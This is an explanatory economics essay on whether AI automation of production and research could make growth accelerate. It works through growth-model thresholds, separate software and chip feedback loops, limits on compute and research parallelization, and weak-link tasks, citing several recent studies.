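A value of 1 for B is harder to reach. The United States produces about $29 trillion a year with capital worth about $70 trillion, so its B is about 0.4. If AI workers produced as much as people do and needed as much equipment, B would stay near 0.4, and the same savings and depreciation would give growth of only 6%. For growth to reach 30%, machinery would have to become much cheaper for what it produces, or AI workers would have to need much less of it.

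Erdil and Besiroglu calculate how cheap AI workers would have to be for growth to reach 30% without any new technology. In their model, the cost of an AI system that does one person's work can be at most

$150,000 × s^(10/7)

The limit is about $15,000 with savings of 20%, and about $40,000 with savings of 40%. The lower figure was also their estimate of the cost of enough computing to match a human brain. If the brain does ten times as many operations as they assumed, an AI worker would cost $150,000 and the economy would have to save everything it produced. They expect the cost of hardware to halve about every 2.5 years, which would offset this tenfold increase in a little over eight years.

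These limits leave out depreciation, although Erdil and Besiroglu assume elsewhere that a chip lasts three years. If AI workers and other capital depreciate by 30% a year, the savings rate needed rises from 20% to 40%.

The result also depends on AI workers needing very little equipment. In the model, growth is fastest when 70% of investment goes to AI workers and 30% to other capital. An AI worker costing $15,000 would then have about $6,400 of equipment, compared with about $424,000 for an American worker today. That may be enough to write software, but not to run a steelworks. If work requires more equipment than the model assumes, growth would be much slower unless AI also made equipment cheaper.

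People might also save less if they expect to be much richer soon. Trammell and Korinek reply that faster growth also raises the return on saving, and that under standard assumptions about preferences, savings cannot fall quickly enough to stop growth from accelerating. Savings could fall that quickly if people became much less willing to put off consumption as they grew richer.

Growth can accelerate even if people do all the research, because better technology raises B. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) gives this as its first example of a growth explosion. If B keeps rising, the growth rate rises without limit, but output stays finite at every date.

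A fixed supply of land would change that result by preventing growth from accelerating forever. If land earned 5% of income and machines did all the work, growth would settle at 20 times the rate of technological progress. With technology improving at 1.3% a year, as in the earlier calculation for the leading economies, output would grow at 26% a year, which is still close to the threshold for explosive growth.

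Full automation of production may not require better robots. In a model from Trammell and Korinek, rising wages eventually make it profitable to build any machine that can do a person's work, however expensive. Suppose such a robot costs $1 million and lasts as long as other equipment. If capital earns a third of income, the robot becomes worth building once capital per worker exceeds $500,000, which is not far above the American figure. This assumes that someone knows how to build a robot that can do every job, and that it costs nothing to run.

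### When machines can replace workers

AI can have these effects without being a perfect replacement for people. The effects depend on the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour, which measures how easily one can replace the other. An economy can keep growing by adding machines alone if this elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, a fixed number of workers eventually limits output, however many machines they have.

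The table shows the output of one worker with more and more machines, when capital and labour have equal weight.

| Machines | Output at elasticity 0.5 | Output at elasticity 1 | Output at elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 10,000 | 2.00 | 100 | 2,550 |

With an elasticity of 0.5, output never exceeds 2. With an elasticity of 2, each machine adds less at first, but output per machine never falls below 0.25. Capital can then grow at a steady rate, as in the case where machines do everything. The worker's share of income falls from a half to 1% by the last row, but the wage still rises because more machines make the worker somewhat more productive.

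The elasticity today is probably no higher than 1, so AI would have to change how capital and labour work together, not just add better tools. Aghion and colleagues note that with an elasticity above 1 in research, growth could explode even without further automation, because researchers would not be essential. They focus on elasticities below 1 partly because no such explosion has happened.

Fast growth is also possible if AI replaces workers only in making machines. If machines can build more machines without people, capital can grow quickly even though shops and hospitals still need workers. Consumption then grows at a fixed fraction of capital's growth rate, but only if the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in producing consumer goods is exactly 1. For example, if that fraction were a third and capital grew by 30% a year, consumption would grow by about 10% a year.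 With an elasticity below 1, consumption would grow only as fast as technology made workers more productive.

### If AI automates only research

Suppose AI does all the research, but people still do their current share of the work of producing goods and services. Research effort can then grow with output, because a richer economy can buy more AI researchers. This is a feedback loop, but it is probably too weak to make growth accelerate on its own.

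If labour's share of income is 0.6 and capital's is 0.4, doubling technology raises output to about 3.2 times its previous level, including the effect of the extra capital that a richer economy builds. The economy can then pay for about 3.2 times as much research. But with β at 3.1, keeping technology growing at the same rate takes nearly nine times as much research, so each doubling takes longer than the last.

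Trammell and Korinek get an even weaker loop, because they assume extra capital adds little to production without more workers. If λ/β is one third, fully automating research raises long-run technology growth from a third of the population growth rate to half of it. With population growing at 0.4% a year, technology growth rises from 0.13% to 0.2%. If population stops growing, technology growth still falls towards zero.

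However, AI could temporarily boost growth by a large amount. Suppose AI suddenly increases research effort tenfold, and research then stays at that level. If λ is 1, technology growth jumps from 1.3% to 13% a year, then falls to 5% after about four years and back to 1.3% after 22. By then, technology has slightly more than doubled.

Even that may be too optimistic, because we can estimate only the ratio of λ to β from Bloom and colleagues' data. Both could be about a tenth as large, with λ at 0.1 and β at 0.31, and fit the data equally well. Crowding among researchers would then be so severe that a tenfold increase in effort would raise technology growth only from 1.3% to 1.6%.

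The boost might still last long enough to change the economy permanently. Trammell and Korinek point out that AI researchers could work on robots and on AI that can do production work. Automating research might then lead fairly quickly to automated production, even if it could not sustain faster growth by itself.

Aghion and colleagues reach a more dramatic result for research alone, in which income becomes infinite at a finite date. However, their example requires β to be below 1, and they acknowledge that the evidence points to ideas getting harder to find. With β at 3.1, growth in the same example would slow.

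### If AI automates both

The loop is much stronger if AI does some of the work in both production and research. Let fY be the share of labour's production tasks that machines do, and let fA be the corresponding share in research. Assume again that λ is 1 and the number of people is constant.

Suppose output rises by 1% and the capital stock eventually rises by 1% as well. This increases output in three ways:

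1. Existing kinds of equipment add α%, where α is capital's original share of income.
2. Machines doing people's work add fY·(1−α)%.
3. Machines increase research effort by fA%, which eventually improves technology by fA/β%.

Growth accelerates if the total is more than 1%. Subtracting α and dividing by 1−α gives the condition

fY + fA/((1−α)·β) > 1

This is the earlier condition a + λ/β > 1, except that machines may now do only part of the work. Aghion and colleagues derive the same result in different notation, as do Trammell and Korinek. Trammell found and corrected an error in the original proof by Aghion and colleagues, which is marked in an annotated copy of their chapter, but the correction did not change the condition.

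With labour's share, 1−α, at 0.6 and β at 3.1, the sums are as follows.

| Share of production tasks done by machines | Share of research tasks done by machines | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.54 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.77 |
| 65% | 65% | 1.00 |
| 46% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 100% | 100% | 1.54 |

Automating research alone is far from enough to make growth accelerate. If AI does the same share of tasks in research and production, growth accelerates once that share passes about 65%. If AI does all the research, it must also do 46% of production tasks. If AI does all the production, output grows at a steady rate even with technology fixed, and any automation of research makes growth accelerate.

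The results depend on how hard research is. With β at 4.0, Roodman's value based on research spending, fully automating research gives 0.42, and the equal share rises to 71%. Ekerdt and Wu put λ/β at about 0.6 after removing the effect of researchers' falling average ability. With that value, automating only research gives exactly 1, and the equal share falls to 50%.

Land makes little difference here. If machines did all the production and land earned 5% of income, growth would still accelerate once machines did about 16% of research. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect hyperbolic growth in nearly every case where AI automates both production and research, until natural resources become much scarcer than they are now.

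The condition treats all research as one activity. AI software and chips have improved much faster for a given increase in research effort than the rest of the economy, and Davidson and colleagues find that with separate loops for them, growth can accelerate with far less automation elsewhere. The condition also assumes an elasticity of 1 between tasks. If the remaining human tasks are harder to do without, a share of 65% would not be enough. Passing the threshold only means that growth speeds up, and it could still take a long time to reach 30%.

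### A one-time jump in output

Erdil and Besiroglu name three possible drivers of explosive growth. One is the loop in which ideas, capital and AI workers all grow with output. Another is a fast-growing AI workforce, which could raise output even without better technology. The third is a one-time jump in output as AI takes over many tasks within a short period.

For example, suppose AI does 90% of tasks so cheaply that they no longer limit output, and people do the remaining 10%, so each of those tasks gets ten times as much labour. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, output rises by another factor of ten because the other tasks no longer limit it, making the total increase 100-fold. If this increase took less than about 17 years, growth would average more than 30% a year over that period, even if growth then returned to its old rate.

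This example requires an enormous number of AI workers. If AI could add only nine times as much work as people already do, output would rise at most tenfold, even with every task automated. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated that all the world's computing hardware at the time they wrote could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the American labour force. No one knows whether people would be left with 10% of tasks or a much larger share. Erdil and Besiroglu consider this argument weaker than the other two.

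Erdil and Besiroglu put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. Trammell and Korinek give no probability, but they are confident that automating production would greatly raise growth. They think automating research alone might not. Aghion and colleagues show that full automation could cause a growth explosion, but emphasise that a few essential tasks could prevent one.

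### Copying, speed and shared learning

Each person added to the human population has to learn from the beginning, whereas developers can train an AI system once and run many copies of it, which spreads the cost of training over all the copies. Developers can also test several systems and copy only the best, while recruiting more human researchers tends to lower the average ability of researchers.

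AI researchers could also think faster, which would avoid some of the crowding that limits large research communities. If λ is 0.5, ten times as many researchers make only 3.2 times as much progress. The original number of researchers working ten times as fast would make ten times as much, as long as they did not have to wait for experiments.

Trammell and Korinek suggest that larger AI systems might also raise λ, so that research effort would face less crowding than it does today. An additional human researcher is a separate brain that can communicate only slowly with others, whereas extra computing power can go into one larger system whose parts exchange information quickly.

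Such a system might also find ideas that people miss. A person can master only a small part of what is known, and this becomes a greater handicap as knowledge grows. An AI system that could draw on many fields might combine their ideas, which would lower β. But Aghion and colleagues distinguish the limit on what one person can master from a shortage of good ideas left to find. Better researchers can overcome the limits of human memory and attention, but they cannot increase the number of possible discoveries. The high measured value of β probably reflects both problems, and nobody knows how much each contributes.

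### Where the comparison with population may fail

In Kremer's model, each additional person can do the whole range of human work, whereas more computing power adds workers only for tasks that AI can already do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) therefore separates two kinds of AI progress. Efficiency improvements let the same chips do more of the same work, which is like population growth for AI. Capability improvements let AI do new kinds of work without adding AI workers. If only efficiency improves, people remain essential for the tasks that AI cannot do. Capability improvements alone could let AI do more of the research in principle, but there would be too few AI workers to do it.

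Copies may also be less varied than people. Simon argued that a large population duplicates little of its work because people choose different combinations of ideas. Ten million copies of one model might all work on the same combination. Developers could assign each copy different work, which nobody can do with the world's scientists, but how much variety this would produce is unknown.

AI systems doing research may also need information that only the wider economy can provide. Engineers learn how to improve a machine partly by seeing it work and fail in use. Trammell and Korinek warn that even a large number of virtual Einsteins could run short of such information if the economy grew slowly, which would weaken the boost from automating research alone. The shortage would matter less if AI also automated production, because output would then grow fast and generate more information.

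The human population also grew without businesses having to invest in it, whereas companies build AI researchers only if they expect to profit from their discoveries. If inventions came very quickly, each would soon be overtaken by the next, and companies might not earn back the cost of developing it. In one model by Aghion and colleagues, AI speeds up the first step of each invention while people still do the second. Inventions are then replaced sooner, which discourages investment in the human step and can slow growth. The condition for accelerating growth leaves out this problem, although governments could pay for research that companies no longer found profitable.

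More people also meant more consumers, so doubling the population would double output even if each person consumed no more than before. AI workers are not consumers in the same sense, so the extra output has to go to people or into new investment. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this could make explosive growth harder, particularly if AI does little to speed up research. But they argue that raising everyone to the living standards of the richest people in their country would increase output by orders of magnitude without requiring new products. At 30% growth a year, output would rise a hundredfold in less than 18 years, so this demand could support explosive growth for only about that long.

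## How much automation would be enough?

If AI did the same share of tasks in research and in production, growth would start to accelerate once that share passed about 65%. That figure is based on treating all research as equally hard. When Davidson and colleagues model research on AI software and on computer chips separately, the threshold falls to about 13%. Most of the drop comes from a single estimate of how much chips improve with more research effort.

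### Separate loops for software and chips

The model has three research sectors. Software research gets more AI work out of each chip, for example through better training methods. Chip research makes each chip more powerful. General research improves technology in the rest of the economy, which raises output, and higher output pays for more chips.

The amount of work AI systems can do depends on the number of chips, their quality and the quality of the software. Doubling any of these doubles the amount of work. The extra work can go into every sector, so better software speeds up chip research and better chips speed up software research.

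With the authors' estimates, growth accelerates when

1·fS + 5·fH + 0.53·fA + fY > 1

Here fS, fH and fA are the shares of tasks that AI does in software, chip and general research, and fY is its share in producing goods and services. To see where the numbers come from, suppose the amount of AI work rises by 1% while the number of people stays the same, and take λ as 1:

- Software research effort rises by fS%. Research difficulty, β, is 1 for software, so software also improves by fS%.
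- Chip research effort rises by fH%. β is only 0.2, the same as Bloom and colleagues' estimate for chip density, so chips improve by 5·fH%.
- General research effort rises by fA%. With β at about 3.1, technology improves by 0.32·fA%, and output rises by 0.53·fA% once the economy has built more capital.
- AI's work in production raises output by another fY%, again once capital has caught up.

Each 1% gain in software, chip quality or output then provides 1% more AI work. If the four effects add up to more than 1%, each round of the loop produces a larger percentage gain than the last, and growth speeds up. Keeping only the last two effects gives the earlier one-sector condition.

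### Why the chip estimate matters most

When AI does the same share of tasks everywhere, the coefficients add up to 7.53, so the threshold is 1/7.53, or about 13%. Automating 20% of chip research would be enough even if AI did nothing else. Automating all software research would bring the sum to exactly 1, where AI progress continues at a steady rate. Any automation elsewhere would then make progress accelerate.

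The next table recalculates these thresholds with different estimates for chips and software.

| Estimates used | Same share everywhere | Chip research alone | Software research alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| The authors' values (software 1, chips 5) | 13% | 20% | 100% reaches the boundary |
| Chips 2.5 | 20% | 40% | 100% reaches the boundary |
| Chips cannot improve further | 40% | Never enough | 100% reaches the boundary |
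| Software 0.5 | 14% | 20% | Never enough |
| Software 2 | 12% | 20% | 50% |

Halving the chip estimate raises the general threshold from 13% to 20%, while halving the software estimate raises it by only about one point. But the software estimate matters a great deal if AI automates software research long before other work.

An estimate of 5 for chips may be too high. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) also start from about 5 in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a rough research note for the organisation Forethought. They lower this to 3 because people's thinking may account for only 60% of what goes into chip research, then double it to 6 because better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI. Next they reduce it to about 4 because chips are getting harder to improve, and lower it further because some experts think current chip designs are approaching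 fundamental limits. A value of 4 would put the general threshold at 15%, and 3 would put it at 18%. The adjustments are mostly guesses, but the estimate would have to be very wrong to bring the threshold back to 65%. Even with no further progress in chips, the threshold would be 40%.

As in the one-sector model, a fixed supply of land hardly changes the threshold. If 5% of income went to land instead of labour, the threshold would rise by about a tenth of a percentage point.

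It is harder to say how close AI is to these shares. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the AI company Anthropic. By May 2026, AI was writing over 80% of the company's approved code. The share of its R&D work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March to 26% in August. If 26% were the right value of fS for the whole industry, AI would still have to do about 15% of chip research for growth to accelerate, or more if part of the gain in chips came from other inputs. The model weights tasks by how much they contribute to research, so 26% of the work may account for more or less than 26% of the progress.

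### A singularity in six years

In one simulation, AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in the other sectors. The model reaches a singularity, where its equations give an infinite value, within about six years.

The simulation starts with software progress of 110% a year. It raises AI's share of the work in a single jump and then holds it constant, whereas companies would adopt AI gradually and might keep automating more. It also uses investment rates that the authors call unrealistic. The six-year result shows how strong the loop could be under these assumptions, but it is not a forecast.

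| Share of tasks AI does | Sum in the condition | Time to the singularity |
|---|---|---|
| 13.3% everywhere | 1.00 | Never |
| 15% everywhere | 1.13 | About 16 years |
| 20% everywhere | 1.51 | About 9 years |
| All software research, 5% elsewhere | 1.33 | About 6 years |

The last case has a lower sum than the case with 20% everywhere, yet it reaches the singularity sooner. The sum determines whether growth accelerates in the long run, but the timing also depends on where AI is used and how fast each sector is already improving. Software is improving much faster than the rest of the economy, so automating all software research has a large effect early on.

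Growth can also stay slow for a long time after the economy crosses the threshold. If the sum is barely above 1, each doubling takes only slightly less time than the last. With B at 0.05 in the growth equation from the first section, an economy growing at 3% a year would take 600 years to reach 30% a year.

Software progress might even slow at first. It is fast today partly because companies keep adding researchers and chips. If the number of human researchers stopped growing, AI did 15% of software research and the amount of AI work quadrupled every year, research effort would grow by only 23% a year (4 to the power 0.15 is 1.23). With β at 1, that would sustain software progress of 23% a year, far below 110%. The loop could still accelerate later, but from a lower starting rate.

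Fast AI progress also has a limited effect on output while people do most of the work. If AI did 5% of production and 5% of general research, a fourfold yearly increase in AI work would eventually raise output by about 11% a year. AI work would have to grow about thirtyfold a year for output to grow by 30%. The model can produce such growth shortly before its singularity, when AI work increases without limit, but its equations are least reliable then. If the tasks that people still do are harder to replace than the model assumes, even thirtyfold growth would not be enough.

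### How quickly does research improve software?

Researchers estimate the coefficient for software by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. The ratio of the two growth rates, usually written r, equals λ/β when progress is steady. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, software progress still accelerates when r is above 1, but slows when r is below 1.

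Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* introduced new methods for this comparison. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list the resulting values of r for four kinds of software: 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for training image-recognition systems and 3.5 for problem solvers. The values fall on both sides of 1, and only the image-recognition figure comes from training neural networks, the technology behind today's AI.

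Other estimates for AI are mostly a little above 1. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* measures research effort by the number of human researchers and finds that software has probably improved faster than effort has grown. Davidson and Thomas Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6, in a companion Forethought paper, *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* They admit that guesswork and subjective judgement significantly influence their results. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research. They calculate that if r stayed that high after full automation and nothing else held research back, AI progress would reach ten times today's pace within about a year and a half.

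These studies do not independently confirm one another, because they rely on much of the same historical data and Davidson wrote or co-wrote several of them, including the paper by Chan and colleagues.

The results also depend on how fast AI software is improving, which few people outside the leading companies can measure. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, collect estimates of how quickly the computing needed to reach a given level of ability is falling. One estimate for training the largest models is 2.5-fold a year, a common older estimate is threefold, and a recent one for all software improvements together is tenfold. If research effort has tripled each year, as they assume, r is 0.8, 1 and 2.1 respectively. With a fixed number of chips, software progress would fade at the lowest value and accelerate strongly at the highest.

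Research effort is just as hard to measure. In July 2026, OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run AI coding systems had grown 100-fold in six months. Nobody outside the company knows how large that share was initially. If it was already large enough to matter, research effort has been growing much faster than threefold a year, and r is lower than these estimates imply.

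### Can AI research already sustain itself?

The value of r is little guide to whether AI can do the remaining research tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* therefore gives separate conditions for making AI run more efficiently and for extending the range of tasks it can do. Each time cumulative research effort doubles, the work that a fixed stock of chips can do and the maximum rate of research that the remaining human tasks allow must each more than double. If AI could do 90% of tasks, for example, that maximum rate would be about 370 times what people could achieve alone, under the paper's assumption about how well one task can replace another.

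The paper's best estimates are 1.07 doublings for efficiency and 3.45 for the maximum. The second figure comes from the length of software and research tasks that AI can complete half the time, measured by how long each task takes a skilled person. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, finds that this length has doubled every four to seven months. Both estimates are above 1, but their ranges, 0.45 to 2.52 and 0.60 to 8.22, extend below it. In the paper's random draws from the plausible ranges, software progress on a fixed stock of chips accelerates by itself 49% of the time. That share is zero among the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest.

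Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill also put the chance that software progress would accelerate by itself at about 50%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because any such calculation gives roughly even odds when r is near 1. They raise the chance to about 75% if AI also designs chips, and to about 90% if AI and robots build them too. All three figures leave out regulation and other human barriers.

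Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much more productive researchers become when AI improves. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which scores models on a single scale. Doubling software efficiency has raised a model's score by about 4.5 points. If r is 1, AI progress can sustain its own acceleration only if those 4.5 points roughly double research effort, an increase of about 15% per point.

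The actual figure has been lower. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out in February 2025, studies did not clearly show that AI made programmers more productive. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and in a later survey, Anthropic's technical staff said that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. Doubling software efficiency would then raise research effort by only about 48%, so the loop would not sustain itself.

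A fourfold gain is probably too high, since people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and better coding does not speed up every part of research. But the 9% is an average over the whole period, and Cunningham and colleagues think each further point now adds more than it used to. The threshold would also fall from 15% to about 7% if software efficiency really improves tenfold a year, and 9% would then be enough. The calculation therefore gives some reason to think the loop is still too weak, but it depends on that growth rate, which could be wrong by a large factor.

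Even a self-sustaining loop of AI software improvement could have little effect on most of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow abilities that AI needs to improve its own software from the broad abilities needed for other work. A computer can quickly check whether a new training method uses less computing, so AI may become very good at finding such methods. Judging whether a business plan or a medical treatment is good takes longer and requires information that may not exist yet. If progress in narrow abilities did not carry over to broad ones, software would improve faster while economic growth hardly changed.

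An acceleration in software progress could also be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use 50 units of computing, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that process's computing to almost nothing lowers the total from 100 units to about 50, so overall efficiency can at most double. Progress would look self-sustaining for a while, then stall until AI learned to improve the other process.

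### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers have to test their ideas by training models, so adding researchers without adding chips leaves each with less computing power. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's computing for research and development in 2024, and final training runs only 10%.

They also cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of training AI models. Suppose computing for experiments accounts for the other two thirds and has an elasticity of substitution of 1 with researchers. A thousand times as many researchers on the same chips would then increase research effort only tenfold. If the coefficient of 1 for software describes the effect of increasing both researchers and computing, the coefficient for researchers alone would be a third. The sum in the six-year simulation would fall from 1.33 to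 0.66, and growth would no longer accelerate. More and better chips would help, because they can run both experiments and AI researchers, but not enough to bring the sum back above 1.

The general threshold would rise much less, from 13% to about 15%, because it depends mostly on chips. A shortage of computing for experiments is therefore a strong objection to an explosion driven by software alone, but a weaker one to the full model.

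Nobody has measured how well researchers can make up for a shortage of computing. One attempt used changes in the price of researchers relative to computing, but it was inconclusive. According to Chan and colleagues, the limited data suggest that software alone could not produce an explosion if experiments have to grow in step with the largest models. It still could if researchers can learn what they need from small experiments. Researchers can already predict some results for large models from very small ones, but a method that works at a small scale may fail at a larger one.

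Better software also lets researchers run experiments with less computing, which Forethought considers one of the more plausible ways round the problem. If a training method needs half as much computing, researchers can run twice as many experiments of the same size on the same chips. This helps less if they use the saved computing to test larger models.

Software improvements may depend on having more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study finding that methods for training models have improved about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scales, but only 1.5-fold at small ones. If so, past software progress would be a poor guide to what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing. In an extreme case, new methods would be useful only on ever larger computers, so AI would stop improving on existing ones however many methods researchers found.

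### How many researchers can work at once?

The usual research equation puts no upper limit on how fast technology can advance at a given moment. With λ at 0.5, a million times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and multiplying their number by another hundred speeds it up another tenfold.

In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, Trammell (2026) considers this implausible. A robot factory cannot double its productivity in ten minutes, no matter how many of today's engineers work on it. They have to find possible improvements, make the changes and test them, usually several times over, and some of these steps must wait for the results of earlier ones.

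In Trammell's model, useful research effort is the smaller of the effort available and the effort that existing tools can divide up and coordinate. If current tools let only 10,000 researchers work usefully on a problem, another million make no difference until the tools improve. An accurate factory simulator, for example, would let engineers test many changes at once.

Growth after full automation then depends on how quickly those tools improve. If the number of researchers who can work usefully together grows at least as fast as the number available, the usual models are right. If it grows more slowly than that but faster than technology, progress still explodes, but later. If it grows more slowly than technology, automation may raise the growth rate without making it accelerate indefinitely.

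AI researchers should be easier to coordinate than people, so automation could allow a large one-time increase in how many can work together. After that, the limit on their number would have to keep rising. Training runs also include calculations that must be done in sequence, so adding chips allows more experiments to run at once but doesn't make any of them finish sooner.

Trammell still expects automated research to cause a technological explosion. But we cannot estimate the limit from past data, because there have probably never been enough human researchers to reach it. Researchers could look for it by giving larger and larger groups of AI systems the same research problem for a fixed time and recording when additional systems stop helping. Until someone does this, forecasts of how fast automated research could become are much less certain than estimates of r suggest.

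### How long does each improvement take?

Even with enough computing and well-coordinated researchers, each improvement takes time. Ord shows that a feedback loop can reach infinity in a finite time only if the time each cycle takes shrinks towards zero quickly enough.

Ord illustrates this with Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model. AI researchers work on making computers faster, which makes the researchers faster too. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the next six months, and so on. All the doublings take four years in total, at which point speed is infinite.

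Now suppose that designing and building a faster computer always takes at least a month. The first five doublings take just under four years, as before, but each later one takes a month. Computers then become about 4,000 times as fast every year, but the growth rate stays constant. Ord thinks AI progress could similarly speed up while AI shortens each cycle of the loop, then continue at a fast but steady rate until it approaches some other limit.

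Some improvements take much longer than others. An AI system may need only seconds to rewrite the program that manages its work, but this alone is unlikely to make it much more capable. Training a new leading model can take three months or more, although developers can also keep improving an existing one. Developing a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades.

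This is a particular problem for the 13% threshold. Chip research supplies 5 of the 7.53 points in the sum, but new chips take much longer to reach users than new software, because companies have to design them, build factories and make them in large numbers. Software can improve quickly but is close to the boundary on its own, and the chip improvements that could take the economy well past it would probably take many years.

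## Could a few tasks that AI cannot do hold back growth?

The thresholds of 65% and 13% assume an elasticity of substitution of 1 between tasks. If the elasticity is below 1, the tasks that improve most slowly will limit total output, no matter how much of the other work AI does. Economists call such tasks weak links. Michael Kremer, who built the population model, published a well-known version of this idea in 1993 and called it the O-ring theory, after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

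### When one task becomes unlimited

Take an economy with only two tasks, done in amounts X₁ and X₂:

Y = (s·X₁^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−s)·X₂^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution. Both amounts start at 1, so output does too, and s is the share of income that initially pays for the first task. When σ is below 1, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is negative. As X₁ grows without limit, its term therefore shrinks to zero, and output approaches

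(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

With σ at 0.5, output behaves like average speed on a journey. If a trip takes an hour by train and an hour by ferry, even an instantaneous train would only double the average speed, because the ferry would still take an hour.

In slides for a May 2026 talk, Charles Jones, the Stanford economist who proposed semi-endogenous growth, applies this to software. Software is about 2% of US output, so if the elasticity σ is 0.5, unlimited software would make the country only about 2% richer. The table gives the formula's results for other elasticities and larger parts of the economy, with output starting at 1.

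| What becomes unlimited | Share of income | Output if σ is 0.3 | Output if σ is 0.5 | Output if σ is 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 1.009 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| All cognitive work | One third | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Everything except 5% of the economy | 95% | 3.6 | 20 | 8,000 |

Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) reports that the 19% gain from unlimited cognitive work also appears in Jones's essay on the subject. The gain is surprisingly small partly because the calculation holds the amount of work on every other task fixed, which amounts to assuming that the people whose jobs AI has taken produce nothing.

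Cognitive work earns about half of all labour income. If the people who do it moved into the remaining jobs and did them as well as those already there, the labour in those jobs would double. Output would then rise by about 48% instead of 19%. If the economy also doubled its equipment, output would reach 2.4 times its starting level. Programmers would need time to retrain as electricians or nurses, so the gain may be closer to 19% at first, but it would be larger in the long run.

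### Computers became abundant and earned less

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that a desktop computer has 100 million times as many transistors as people had access to in the 1970s, yet nobody is 100 million times as productive. A person still has to decide which matrix to invert, even though a computer can do the inversion almost instantly.

Computers' share of income fits this account. It rose from about 3.7% of US business income to 4.3% in the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%, according to Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* If computing could easily have replaced other inputs, businesses would have spent a larger share of their money on it as its price fell. With an elasticity below 1, they buy more computing as it gets cheaper, but not enough to make up for the lower price.

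AI could follow the same path. *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online* (Taylor 2026) summarises a study by Mert Demirer and two colleagues, which found that the price of AI output fell roughly a thousandfold. Yet spending on AI chips has grown as a share of the economy. This is only weak evidence of an elasticity above 1, because computers' share also grew at first, while businesses were still finding new uses for them. AI's share of income will be better evidence once its uses stop spreading so quickly.

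Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They cite a review of many studies that found an average elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 0.3, and newer estimates between 0.4 and 0.7. They treat these figures as upper limits for σ because firms automate more tasks when wages rise, which makes labour look easier to replace than it would be if the set of automated tasks were fixed.

### How much past growth came from automation?

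To estimate how quickly weak links disappear, Jones and Tonetti measured how quickly machines took over tasks in the past. In their model, firms do each task with people or machines, whichever is cheaper. The automation rate is the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year.

No official statistics record how far firms have automated their tasks, so Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research, a tool that searches for sources and writes reports. For each industry, it listed 100 to 150 essential tasks that people could do in principle, such as assembling engines and fitting windscreens, and estimated how far firms had automated each one in different decades. Jones and Tonetti then averaged the estimates, giving every task equal weight.

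By this measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, or by about 1.7% a year. In the computer industry the automation rate was 4.2%.

When machines take over some tasks, people can concentrate on the rest. With σ at 0.3, each 1% fall in the share of tasks left to people raises labour's productivity by 1/(1−σ)%, or 1.43%. An automation rate of 1.7% a year would therefore raise it by 2.4% a year. Labour's productivity, measured as the model requires, actually grew by 2.3% a year. The difference, −0.1% a year, is the combined effect of people getting better at the tasks they still do and any other general improvement. Machines must then have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

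This calculation assumes that the tasks firms automate take at least as much labour as the average remaining task. Jones and Tonetti justify this with Moravec's paradox, the observation that work people find hard, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, while walking or handling objects is easy for people and hard for machines.

They then calculated what would have happened if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task. Productivity growth up to 2023 would have been at least 87% lower. Machines would have become extremely good at a third of all tasks, but those tasks would have mattered less and less. Capital's share of income would have fallen to almost nothing, compared with the actual 42%.

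In the model, productivity rises after firms switch from people to machines, because the machines keep improving faster than workers would have. The switch itself brings no gain, because firms make it when the two cost the same.

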